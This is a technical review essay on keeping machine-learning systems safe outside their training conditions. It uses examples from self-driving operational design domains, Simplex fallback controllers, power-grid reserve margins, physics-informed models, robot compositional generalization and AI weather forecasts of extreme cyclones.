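Koopman, grid planners and the committee behind the car-safety standard ISO 21448 all work from some version of the principle that safety should not depend on a model being right about conditions it has never encountered. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems*, contrasts machine-learning engineers, who typically gather data from as many sources as possible, with safety engineers, who begin by defining where a system will operate and how much risk is acceptable. For a self-driving lorry on a freeway, the acceptable risk might be one death per 100 million hours.

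### Writing down where a system may operate

The operational design domain (ODD) is the main tool for setting such limits, and in practice it can be narrow. Shakeri (2024), in *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot system, which worked only in heavy traffic on German motorways, at up to 60 km/h, with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels. In heavy rain it prompted the driver to take over.

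ASAM, a standards association of carmakers and their suppliers, has drafted a language for writing such domains so that computers can check them. A domain in this language is a long true-or-false test on road type, rain, speed and so on. Whoever writes a domain must also choose whether conditions they don't mention count as inside it (permissive mode) or outside it (restrictive mode). Restrictive mode is better for novel conditions, because nobody can have designed a system for conditions they didn't foresee. But a car still has to recognise that it is facing an unlisted condition.

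The simplest way to write a domain is as a list of separate limits, and such a list can admit a dangerous combination. A car's stopping distance is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the reaction time, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a company allows speeds up to 80 km/h, friction down to 0.3 and sight distances down to 50 metres. With $t=0.5$ seconds:

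| Speed | Friction | Sight distance | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 0.8 (dry road) | 50 m | 43 m |
| 80 km/h | 0.3 (slippery road) | 150 m | 95 m |
| 40 km/h | 0.3 | 50 m | 27 m |
| 80 km/h | 0.3 | 50 m | 95 m |

Any two of the three conditions can be at their limits without danger as long as the third is well within its own. With all three at their limits, the car would hit an obstacle at about 59 km/h, even though each value is on the permitted list.

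ASAM's language also allows conditional limits. In one of its examples, a system may drive at up to 80 km/h, but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. That lower limit would prevent the crash in the last row. Better still, the company could calculate the limit from the stopping-distance formula, which allows about 56 km/h on the slippery road with 50 metres of visibility. Both solutions require someone to know that fog, speed and friction interact.

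For most combinations nobody has such a formula. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (2019), Koopman and Fratrik sort what developers of self-driving cars should consider into four categories: operating conditions, objects and events, the car's own manoeuvres, and faults. They want developers either to exclude each combination across these categories from the car's operational design domain or to ensure that the car handles it. Calling a combination unlikely isn't enough, because a large fleet often encounters unlikely conditions.

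Koopman and Fratrik's list already included people directing traffic by hand, and Waymo reported that the Austin crash happened within its car's operational design domain. Koopman and Fratrik also warned that some combinations may be dangerous even after engineers have dealt with each factor individually. They left open how to work through so many combinations and called this an essential next step.

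### Checking the limits and leaving safely

A written limit works only if the car can detect when it has reached it. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), specifies how to write an ODD but sets no requirements for monitoring it. Some developers check quantities such as speed and weather while the car drives, and others check whether the model's inputs stay within the ranges of its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on vision-based aircraft landing, points out that these two kinds of boundary don't always match. It also notes the harder problem that engineers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain.

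One response is to derive the operational design domain (ODD) from the data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) treats the ODD as a region in a space with one dimension per condition. Unlike a list of ranges, such a region can exclude a combination missing from the data, such as snow at night. The method avoids neural novelty detectors because a learned detector would need its own safety evidence and ODD.

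Under ISO 34503, a car that reaches the edge of its domain should either hand over to a person who is ready to drive or begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). The manoeuvre should end in a minimal risk condition, which SAE International, an engineers' association, defines as a stable, stopped condition. The paper notes that a stopped car may still be unsafe because its position can carry more risk than people accept.

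Leaving safely also takes time. If a driver gets ten seconds to take over, a car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres before the handover is complete, so it has to react before the rain becomes too heavy. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) therefore asks developers to show separately that the car detects the exit and that detection leads to the manoeuvre. It also suggests counting how many of these manoeuvres end in a minimal risk condition. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues that the abilities a car must retain depend on the fault, because sometimes the car should keep driving with reduced capability rather than stop.

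### Hazards that nobody has listed

ISO 21448 deals with harm from systems in which nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but cannot make out a pedestrian in glare. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Scenarios that the car handles acceptably | Scenarios to remove or make safe |
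| Unknown | Scenarios that would cause no harm | Scenarios to discover |

A pedestrian on a snowy night starts in the bottom row if nobody at the company has thought of the case. Once an engineer names it, tests might show that the cameras detect the pedestrian at only 15 metres, which is a known hazard at 30 km/h. The company can then remove the hazard by improving the cameras or, without changing the model, by lowering the speed to 24 km/h or keeping the cars parked.

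The bottom right cell is the difficult one because nobody can list its contents. Developers run varied tests to find what it contains, and try to show that whatever they haven't found is acceptably rare. Suppose a test fleet drives a million kilometres and finds 40 kinds of hazardous scenario, 12 of them only once. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds seen once by the kilometres driven. This puts the chance that the next kilometre brings a new kind at about 12 in a million, but only for driving like that in the test.

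ISO 21448 was not written specifically for learned models. Rabe (2026) observes that it has a process for finding the events that trigger hazards but no explicit support for managing datasets. This gap matters because retraining can change how a model handles a scenario that developers had already classified as safe.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture limits what a learned controller can do during operation. A complex controller normally runs the system, but a much simpler one, whose behaviour engineers can verify, takes over when the system gets close to a state from which the simple controller could not recover it. *Autonomy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Topics and Challenges*, a set of lecture slides, traces this "old idea" to a 1996 report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

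In a car, the simple controller might do nothing but brake. If the state consists of the car's speed and the length of clear road ahead, the recoverable region contains every state in which the stopping distance is shorter than the clear road. Ten times a second, the learned controller proposes a command, and a checking program calculates the worst state the car could be in at the next check. The command goes through if the simple controller could still stop the car in time from that state; otherwise, the simple controller brakes immediately.

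A car travelling at 60 km/h on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, with brakes that take half a second to respond, needs about 55.5 metres to stop. If the system checks the clear road ahead every tenth of a second, the worst case is that the learned controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared until the next check. The car would then cover another 1.7 metres and need 57.4 metres to stop from its higher speed. The simple controller must therefore take over when the clear road falls below about 59 metres. With one check a second, the threshold would be about 94 metres, so faster checks let the learned controller drive for longer.

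The safety argument holds no matter how the learned controller errs, because the argument covers only the checking program, the brakes and the equation of motion, which are simple enough for a mathematical proof. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer describe how such proofs rule out large classes of bad behaviour at design time. They consider it intractable to establish the safety of modern autonomous systems through testing alone.

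However, the proof assumes that the values for clear distance and friction are correct. If the road is icier than the checking program assumes, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the same car needs 150 metres to stop. The clear distance comes from perception, which is very difficult to verify, according to the lecture slides. In Austin, the road looked clear because a large obstruction hid the other car. Simplex would have helped only if the checking program had allowed for a moving vehicle in the hidden space. Out-of-distribution combinations can therefore still make the arrangement fail through the sensors, even when they cannot do so through the learned controller.

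### Spare capacity on the grid

Power grids can't stop at the roadside, so planners rely on spare capacity. The reserve margin is

$$\frac{\text{available capacity}-\text{expected peak demand}}{\text{expected peak demand}}$$

For the winter of the 2021 blackouts, ERCOT's planning figures imply 78,439 MW of capacity before unplanned outages, against an expected peak of 57,699 MW. That left a margin of 20,740 MW, or 36%. The planners didn't have to predict which plants would fail, because the same spare capacity can replace any of them. But unplanned outages at thermal plants exceeded 26,200 MW, which was more than the margin even without counting the extra demand for heating.

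Whether a margin is large enough depends on how often failures happen together. Suppose a grid has 50 equal plants and can do without any eight of them. If each plant is out 5% of the time, independently of the others, more than eight are out at once about 0.08% of the time. Now suppose that storms cover 1% of the time and raise each plant's chance of being out to 25%, while the chance in calm weather falls slightly, so that the average stays at 5%. More than eight plants are then out at once about 1% of the time, roughly 13 times as often.

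Grid planners also follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose three parallel lines, each rated at 500 MW, carry 900 MW between them. If one fails, the other two carry 450 MW each and the grid survives. If a second fails, the last line would carry 900 MW, and its protective equipment would disconnect it. After the first failure, operators therefore reduce the total flow to 500 MW, so that the grid can again survive the loss of either remaining line.

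This adjustment may take half an hour. The rule protects a grid against several failures if there is enough time between them, but a storm can bring down two lines within a minute. Planners focus on single losses partly because they can check them all. A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 possible single losses, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion triples. Planners do study some multiple losses, such as two circuits on the same towers, but choosing which ones to study depends on knowing what the elements have in common.

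Cost is a reason to cut every margin of this kind. Dietterich notes that designers who minimise cost or weight end up near the edge of what is feasible, with designs that are robust to known hazards but vulnerable to new ones. Spare capacity that nobody has needed for ten years looks like waste, even if it went unused only because no severe storm came.

### Models that contain physical laws

Engineers can also use their knowledge of physics to make a model accurate under more conditions. In the earlier example of the chemical reactor, operators cut the feed at 180 °C, so the logs contain no hours at full flow above that temperature. Suppose the logs show that at full flow the reactor has a net heat loss of 2 MW at 160 °C and 1.5 MW at 170 °C. A straight line through these two points predicts that the reactor would still lose 0.5 MW at 190 °C and so cool down on its own.

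A chemist knows things about the reaction that aren't in the logs. For example, its heat output might double with every 10 degrees, while the cooling grows in proportion to how far the reactor's temperature is above the coolant's 100 °C. The same two records then imply an output of 1 MW at 160 °C and cooling of 0.05 MW per degree of difference. At 190 °C, the reaction gives off 8 MW and the cooling removes only 4.5 MW, so the reactor heats up faster and faster. Knowing these relationships provides the information missing from the records, much as a known interaction between light and snow would provide the missing $d$.

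Few systems are simple enough to write down completely, so engineers often build hybrid models. One kind adds a learned correction to a physical prediction:

$$\hat y=\text{physics}(x)+g(x)$$

The records determine $g$ only where there are records. But if engineers cap the correction at, say, 10% of the physical prediction, the model cannot stray far from the physics anywhere else. Another kind, the physics-informed neural network, adds a penalty during training:

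$$\text{loss}=\text{error on the records}+\lambda\cdot(\text{violation of the law})^2$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much weight the law gets. The training program can compute the violation for conditions that nobody has recorded, because it needs only the model's output and the equation. Both methods depend on the law continuing to hold. If a different reaction starts at 185 °C, the chemist's model will also be wrong.

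A program can sometimes find the physical law from data. In 2018, researchers in Austria and Germany presented a method that returns equations instead of a neural network's many weights, so that a robot could try a few small movements and predict larger and faster ones. Their press release, *First machine learning method capable of accurate extrapolation* (2018), overstated the novelty, because SINDy, a method from 2016, already recovered equations from data by choosing a few terms from a list that engineers supply.

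### One regime may not teach another

Below 180 °C the reactor cools back down by itself, and above that it runs away. In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state or pattern into which a system eventually settles, and the starting points that lead there form its basin of attraction. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained on data from one basin can learn what happens in another.

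They proved that if the model is a weighted sum of terms from a list that includes the right ones, a single recorded path in one basin is generally enough to determine the system everywhere, with exceptions for certain special paths. They also proved that if the model can be any smooth function, infinitely many models fit the training basin perfectly but are wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount.

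The Duffing system shows why. It behaves roughly like a ball that rolls with friction over a landscape with two hollows. In one common form, its equation is

$$\ddot x=-a\dot x+bx-cx^3$$

where $x$ is the ball's position. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the same in both hollows, so a path that determines them in one hollow determines them in the other. A flexible neural network has no such shared numbers, and nothing in the first hollow prevents it from predicting flat ground where the second one should be.

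The second theorem shows only that bad models exist, not that training will find them, so Göring and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained three widely used kinds of model 50 times each on four paths from one basin. All three kinds generally failed to reproduce the other basin, and more data from the first one didn't help. The same kinds of model learned the whole system when trained on both basins. SINDy succeeded with data from one basin, but only when its list of candidate terms included the cubic term.

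In another experiment, Göring and colleagues took networks that had learned both basins and trained them further on data from only one. The error rose about twentyfold in the other basin and hardly changed in the one used for retraining. If a company keeps retraining a model on normal operation, the model could therefore lose its accuracy in a rare regime, and tests on normal operation would not reveal the loss.

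This is the strongest evidence in favour of built-in structure, though its scope is limited. The networks learned a single system from scratch, so the experiments don't show whether a model pretrained on many systems would do better. SINDy's success also depends on engineers knowing which terms belong on the list. Göring and colleagues expect such knowledge to be uncommon for systems such as the climate or the brain. A very long list doesn't solve the problem, because too many equations would again fit the data.

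### The competence of the whole system

No single method described here covers every gap, which is one reason to judge the system as a whole. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues for this with the example of a delivery drone. Probably nothing happens if the drone's camera misses an unfamiliar bird far away, but the drone may crash if the camera misses a nearby tree. A measure of the camera model's accuracy counts each miss as one error, so it cannot show whether the drone is safe.

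The pattern of errors over time also matters. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is one in ten billion, and they will hardly affect a planner that uses several frames. But on a snowy night, the cause of the first miss is still there in the next frame, so ten in a row may be almost as likely as one.

A robot also has to choose some action even when its monitor flags the model as unreliable. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues therefore want engineers to design the monitor, the planner and the fallback together. A drone that lands at every warning, for example, may come down on a busy road. They add that a robot can often avoid needing a fallback by keeping its model in familiar conditions, such as by flying gently where it has little data on its own dynamics.

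Their case for designing the parts together is convincing, but it sets a high standard. They concede that safety proofs are "virtually unattainable" without restrictive assumptions, because engineers generally cannot identify everything that affects a learned component. In 2022 they still described provably connecting monitors and fallbacks in complex systems as understudied.

### What limits cost

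The obvious objection is that a system with enough limits is safe but not very useful. Drive Pilot's 2024 domain excluded most motorway driving. In one of ASAM's examples, a car whose domain excludes cyclists, fog and snow is not allowed to drive itself in a city where all three occur. Small exclusions also add up. If a domain excludes ten independent conditions, each present 2% of the time, the car is out of service about 18% of the time. Hodge and colleagues describe traditional safety assurance as highly conservative and hard to scale, partly because it requires most of the safety knowledge in advance.

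Limits can even reduce safety. If a robotaxi drives better than people do, each trip it refuses adds some risk when a person drives instead. This argument against limits is serious in ordinary rain, where a fleet may have millions of miles of evidence. It is much weaker on snowy nights if the company has no evidence that its cars drive better than people in those conditions.

Some of the lost operation comes from crude limits. In the stopping-distance example, the list of separate limits would be safe only if the company capped the speed at about 56 km/h everywhere, even on dry roads with a clear view. A limit based on the formula slows the car only when the road is slippery or the view is short. Physical knowledge can therefore make the operating domain wider as well as safer, but only for interactions that someone understands.

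How much usefulness to give up is partly a public decision. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. A narrower operating domain should make that case easier to prove because it has fewer combinations of conditions to account for, but it also attracts fewer customers.

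## Does learning conditions singly prepare a model for them together?

Suppose a car takes 14 metres to brake to a stop from 15 metres per second (54 km/h) on a dry road. It takes 29 metres from the same speed on a wet road, and 57 metres from 30 metres per second on a dry road. Nobody has recorded it braking from 30 metres per second on a wet road. A model that adds the separate effects starts from 14 metres, adds 15 for the water and 43 for the speed, and predicts 72. The stopping distance calculated from physics is 115 metres, and the car would still be travelling at about 66 km/h after 72 metres.

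The three records are enough to get this right. Without the reaction time, the earlier formula for stopping distance is just $d=v^2/(2\mu g)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log d=2\log v-\log\mu-\log(2g)$$

After taking logarithms, speed and friction each have their own term, so their effects add. The wet road doubles the distance because friction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the higher speed quadruples it. Together they multiply the distance by eight, from 14.3 metres to about 115. A model that works with logarithms can therefore predict the missing case, the higher speed on a wet road, from the same data.

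Using logarithms no longer gives the right prediction once reaction time is included. With half a second of reaction time, the three recorded distances become 22, 36 and 72 metres. Multiplying the effects then predicts 120 metres for the missing case, but the true distance is 130. A model that calculates reaction distance and braking distance separately gets this right, but it too fails if water starts to lift the tyres at high speed. If friction on the wet road drops to 0.3 at 30 metres per second, braking alone takes 153 metres, and the three records contain no evidence of that drop.

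### When the recorded cases determine the missing one

A more general version of the braking formula is

$$y=C\bigl(\varphi_1(f_1),\dots,\varphi_k(f_k)\bigr)$$

where $\varphi_i(f_i)$ is the contribution of factor $i$ at its value $f_i$, and $C$ is the rule that combines the contributions. For braking, $C$ adds up logarithms and converts the result back to metres.

A model that fits its training data perfectly will also be right about new combinations if it combines the contributions by the same rule $C$ as the physical system, the training data contain every value the system will meet, and the recorded combinations separate the contributions from one another. Suppose the company had recorded only dry roads at 15 metres per second and wet roads at 30. The records would contain every value, but they wouldn't determine how much of the eightfold increase in distance was due to the water. For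 a wet road at 15 metres per second, either 29 or 57 metres would fit the records.

In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023), Wiedemer and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind for smooth functions and a known $C$. A 2024 follow-up gave a similar guarantee for autoencoders that build a picture object by object, provided the encoder and decoder also stay consistent with each other on new combinations.

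The number of records this takes depends on how many factors interact. For the archive with ten factors of five values each, it is at least the number of unknowns in the model, assuming exact measurements:

| What interacts | Unknown numbers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the effects add) | 41 |
| Pairs of factors | 761 |
| Groups of up to three | 8,441 |
| All ten factors | 9,765,625 |

If the effects of the conditions add, 41 well-chosen records are enough to predict the outcomes of nearly ten million combinations. This is the best theoretical argument for wider data, because it explains how a company could do well with an archive that lacks 90% of the combinations.

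The weak point is $C$, which engineers know for braking but nobody can write down for a camera network that has to detect a pedestrian through lit-up snowflakes. A large neural network also isn't restricted to one rule, so fitting the data doesn't guarantee that it has found the right one. Experiments are needed to tell whether networks find it in practice.

### Robots with new combinations of instructions

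Robot tasks are convenient for testing this because experimenters can choose exactly which combinations to leave out of training. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm pick up one of four objects, put it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. They trained a policy (a model that chooses actions) on only four of them. The first object always went with the first container and the first button, the second with the second, and so on. The training data contained every object, container and button, yet the policy succeeded on just 0.4% of its attempts at the other tasks. Because the three instructions always matched in training, their effects could not be separated, and a policy could follow any one of them and ignore the other two.

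Another policy trained on 16 tasks that together contained every pair of instructions exactly once, much like the table of nine test drives. It succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the 48 tasks it had never practised. A policy trained on all 64 tasks reached 78.6% overall, so leaving out three-quarters of the combinations barely lowered the success rate. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks worked better than training on all 64, because the policy got more practice at each task.

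The policy trained on four tasks had still learned useful skills. After one further demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, its success on the tasks outside the original four rose to 54.7%. Those tasks were no longer strictly new, so the result measures how well engineers can repair a known gap with little extra data. A policy trained from scratch on the same total amount of data did much worse.

Wang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much a policy's average loss can change between training and use. Write $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the one in use, $l_i$ for one instruction, $l_{-i}$ for the others, $l$ for all of them, $z$ for what the robot perceives and $a$ for its action. If the loss always lies between 0 and $M$, the change is at most

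$$M\Bigl(\lVert q(l_i)-p(l_i)\rVert_1+E\lVert q(l_{-i}\mid l_i)-p(l_{-i}\mid l_i)\rVert_1+E\lVert q(z,a\mid l)-p(z,a\mid l)\rVert_1\Bigr)$$

where $E$ is an average over the training data and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. The term on the left measures how far the frequency of single instructions has shifted, the middle term does the same for their combinations, and the term on the right covers the situations and actions that go with them.

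The formula is useful for sorting the causes of failure, but it predicts very little here. If all 64 tasks are equally likely in use, the middle term is 1.875 for the four matched tasks and 1.5 for the 16 tasks. A loss between 0 and $M$ can't change by more than $M$, so the limit allows any result in both cases. The argument for covering pairs therefore depends on the experiment.

Pairs were enough partly because each action depended on only one instruction. In a harder task, the robot had to put two objects in different containers, but the instructions named a container only for the second object, so the right place for the first depended on an instruction about a later step. Policies trained on fewer combinations of first object and second container put both objects in the same container more often. Wang and colleagues also tried a modular policy that received only the instruction for the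 current step. It did well on the 64 independent tasks with sparse training data, but it could not learn to keep the two objects apart, because it placed the first object without information about the second object's container. A car whose software keeps no record of an officer's earlier order has the same problem.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to weather and light. An instruction is a separate input with four possible values, whereas snow changes the whole image and can vary in many more ways. Wang and colleagues expect that longer tasks may need to cover larger groups of instructions. Their policies also failed in about one attempt in five even when no combination was missing, which would be far too often for most equipment.

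### Combining corrections and recognising two faults

In *Compositional Shift Algebra*, Hang and Cai (2026) simulated a robot arm whose camera image shifted, whose commands were distorted, or whose surroundings had different masses and friction. They learned a separate correction for each kind of change, then applied the corrections together when several changes occurred at once. On a block-stacking task, the combined corrections succeeded every time, while the best single correction succeeded 33% of the time.

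The method broke down when the arm had both distorted commands and a two-step delay before it reacted. Applying both corrections as if their order made no difference gave a success rate of 50%, worse than the 83% from correcting the commands alone. Applying them in the right order brought the rate back to 83%. This resembles the mistake in the braking example, where a model had learned the separate effects but combined them by the wrong rule.

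The perfect score needs qualification. Hang and Cai knew in advance which kinds of change could occur, worked only in simulation, and mostly used a scripted controller instead of a learned one. In a cube-picking task, the correction for masses and friction ended up with a weight of zero in every run, so only the camera and command corrections contributed to the result. These two corrections deal with changes to the robot's inputs and outputs, which are easier to undo separately than two physical effects that act on each other.

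Machines can have two faults at once, such as a worn bearing and a chipped gear. Each fault causes vibrations at characteristic frequencies, but factories have many more recordings of one fault than of both together, so researchers have tried to recognise compound faults with models trained only on single ones. A softmax classifier has to divide its probability among the faults it was trained on, so it tends to give one fault a high probability and the other a low one. A model with a separate yes-or-no output for each fault can identify both.

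That is enough if the two vibrations simply add. But one fault can also make the other's vibration stronger and weaker in turn. Suppose one fault alone vibrates at $f_1=25$ Hz and the other at $f_2=500$ Hz. If the slow vibration changes the strength of the fast one by a proportion $m$, the sensor records

$$(1+m\cos 2\pi f_1t)\cos 2\pi f_2t=\cos 2\pi f_2t+\frac m2\bigl[\cos 2\pi(f_2-f_1)t+\cos 2\pi(f_2+f_1)t\bigr]$$

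The recording has peaks at 475, 500 and 525 Hz, but none at 25 Hz. A model that learned to look for a peak at 25 Hz will miss the fault here, although it recognises it perfectly when it occurs alone. Engineers can recover the 25 Hz signal by measuring how the strength of the vibration varies over time, a standard technique in machine monitoring. As with the logarithm in the braking example, they have to know how the effects combine to choose the right measurement.

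### Several changes on the road at once

The most direct test for driving is a simulation study, *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, February 2026). It describes each driving environment by five factors: rural or urban scenery, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. Mallak and Maalouf trained policies that steer directly from camera images, mainly on dry summer days on rural roads with cars, and then changed one to three of the factors. The policies drove in VISTA, a simulator that builds realistic scenes from recorded drives, and each policy's steering determined the next camera images it received.

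Moving from rural to urban scenery reduced success by 31% on average, and moving from day to night also reduced it by 31%. If each change independently left 69% of the successes, both together would reduce success by about 52%. The measured drop for both was 29%, slightly less than for either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make the edges of objects easier to detect in a city at night.

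Their detailed results for one policy cast doubt on that explanation. The table gives its success rates in summer with cars as the other road users:

| | Dry, day | Dry, night | Rain, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 100% (training conditions) | 92.1% | not listed |
| Urban | 60.6% | 84.8% | 80.7% |

Night made the city easier for this policy, but so did rain in daylight, which street lamps cannot explain. Perhaps the dry urban daylight scenes were unusually hard, because of strong shadows or the particular roads recorded, for example. The small drop for urban nights may therefore be due to the difficulty of one of the single-change tests, and be only weak evidence of how city and darkness interact.

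The opposite result, a drop of 81%, came from going from spring to summer and from day to night together. Mallak and Maalouf don't give the drop for spring to summer in daylight, so we can't tell whether the combination was worse than its parts. The drop from autumn to spring was 85%, with no change in light. The spring policy learned from only five recordings and the autumn policy from one, against up to 14 for summer, so weak training could account for much of the 81%.

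The clearest difference was between policies trained from scratch and policies that received features from a pretrained image model. All four policies in this table use a vision transformer, a network that processes an image in patches:

| Factors changed | From scratch | DINO features | CLIP features | BLIP-2 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | – | 100% |
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 87% | 89% |
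| 2 | 56% | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| 3 | 49% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

The policy trained from scratch lost most of its performance at the first change. If each further change had reduced success as much, its success would have fallen to 40% and then 25%. The pretrained features kept success at 85% or more even with three changes, which strongly supports the case for wider data.

The BLIP-2 policy's average success looks flat from one change to three partly because of which conditions the study tested. The averages come from five test conditions with one change, seven with two and only three with three. Dry urban daylight, the hardest setting, appears among the tests with one and two changes, but not among those with three. Without it, the averages are 96% for one change, 92% for two and 90% for three. Success therefore declines slowly as changes accumulate, and the policy still performs far better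 than the one trained from scratch.

Testing conditions one at a time can also miss failures that appear when they combine. A policy trained from scratch on five recordings of snowy winter days succeeded 98% of the time when one condition changed. If two changes had acted independently, it should have succeeded about 96% of the time with both, but it succeeded only 49% of the time. Again, the comparison is rough because the tests with one and two changes covered different conditions, but a company that had tested only single changes would have had no reason to expect such a large drop.

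Adding data helped less than the study's summary suggests. Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 percentage points when the number of recordings rose from five to 14, but that compares a policy trained on spring recordings with one trained on summer recordings. The gain between two summer policies was 4.8 points. More varied data seems to have helped more. When the BLIP-2 policy also trained on rural nights, its success in dry urban daylight rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, although it still had no urban recordings.

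The study has limits that matter for real cars. Each episode lasted only 6.7 seconds (200 steps at 30 frames per second). A car with a 90% chance of getting through each 6.7 seconds would have about a one in 13,000 chance of lasting ten minutes. The factors were also coarse, with one value for all rain and one for all snow. The BLIP-2 policy took 2.4 seconds to process each image, which is too slow for a real car, while the DINO policy took about 0.04 seconds.

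It is also unclear how new the conditions were to the pretrained policies, since the images used to learn their features presumably included cities at night and rural roads in snow. Their success therefore shows that broad data can fill gaps in a narrow archive, but not how such a policy would handle a combination that the broad data also lacks.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

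A weather experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers controlled everything the model learned from. AI weather models train on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use each prediction as the input for the next to forecast further. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained 25 copies of one model, FourCastNet, on different versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015. They then tested all of them on 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class.

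A storm's central pressure falls as it strengthens. In these data, a Category 5 storm has a pressure below 970 hectopascals (hPa). To remove Categories 3 to 5, Sun and colleagues deleted every record with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, either worldwide or in one ocean basin:

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Without a random quarter, but with all strong storms | About as good |
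| Without strong storms anywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Without strong storms in the western Pacific | Storms there strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Without strong storms in the North Atlantic | Storms there strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

The copies trained without strong tropical storms failed badly. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in their training data, they predicted it would weaken. In a later article for mathematicians, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues write that the model confidently predicts mild conditions as a catastrophe approaches. The copies trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on the complete record, so having less data did not cause the failure.

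Removing strong storms from a single basin did much less harm. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, these copies did about as well as copies trained on everything. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because a storm's location can be inferred indirectly from the inputs, and a model could have learned that strong storms happen only in certain places. The test was harder in the Pacific, because about half of the records deleted in the worldwide version came from the western Pacific and only 9% from the North Atlantic. The copies trained without strong Atlantic storms still saw most of the world's strong storms.

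A storm strength missing everywhere is a new value, like fog in the snow example. A strength missing from only one ocean is a new combination of familiar values, like a snowy night. The model partly managed the new combination and failed on the new value. However, storms outside the tropics often have pressures below 988 hPa, and all 25 copies trained on plenty of them. The copies trained without strong tropical storms had therefore seen both low pressure and the tropics separately, so a Category 5 storm was arguably a new combination for them too, and they still failed.

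Sun and colleagues explain this by the physics of the storms. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, and their winds rise steeply as the pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, and low pressure there often goes with moderate wind, so the same pressure reading reflects a different process. The process carried over from one ocean to another, which suggests that a combination is learnable from its parts when the parts work the same way in both settings. This is the condition on $C$ again, and the list of factor values doesn't show whether it holds.

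Global accuracy scores were nearly the same for all versions of the model, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the failure. None of the forecasts that Sun and colleagues checked satisfied the balance between pressure and wind near a storm's centre, whether or not the model had trained on strong storms. The absence of that law therefore doesn't explain why one version succeeded and the other failed, and adding it to the model might not be enough to prevent the failure.

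### Newer weather models

Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, a model from 2022, though they expect others to fail in the same way. Newer results agree with their finding about other regions. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast the extreme rain in Dubai in 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. The review attributes their success to similar rain elsewhere in the world. Another system, *3DTCR* (2026), learned the fine structure of cyclones from the western North Pacific and produced plausible structures for one storm in the eastern Pacific and one in the North Atlantic. Its developers had no detailed reference data for those two storms, and they write that the cases don't establish that it works across basins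 in any measurable sense.

In 2026, researchers began to disagree about whether AI models can forecast record-breaking weather in general. In April, Zhang and colleagues reported that physics-based models did better on records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to the choice of score. Physics-based models tend to score better when researchers look only at extremes that occurred, while AI models tend to score better when false alarms count more heavily than misses.

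Suppose the record temperature is 43 °C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 45 °C and a 70% chance of reaching 40 °C. A model trained to minimise its average squared error predicts the mean, 41.5 °C, so it never forecasts a record on days like this, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. A model that always predicts 45 °C catches every record on such days but is wrong 70% of the time. A probabilistic model can report the 30% chance of a record.

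Studies that allow for this have favoured AI. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that AI models gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and that the ranking hardly changed at record-breaking levels. In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues reported in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that probabilistic AI models beat the leading European physics-based system in every region studied. *Beyond the record* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for most variables and forecast lengths.

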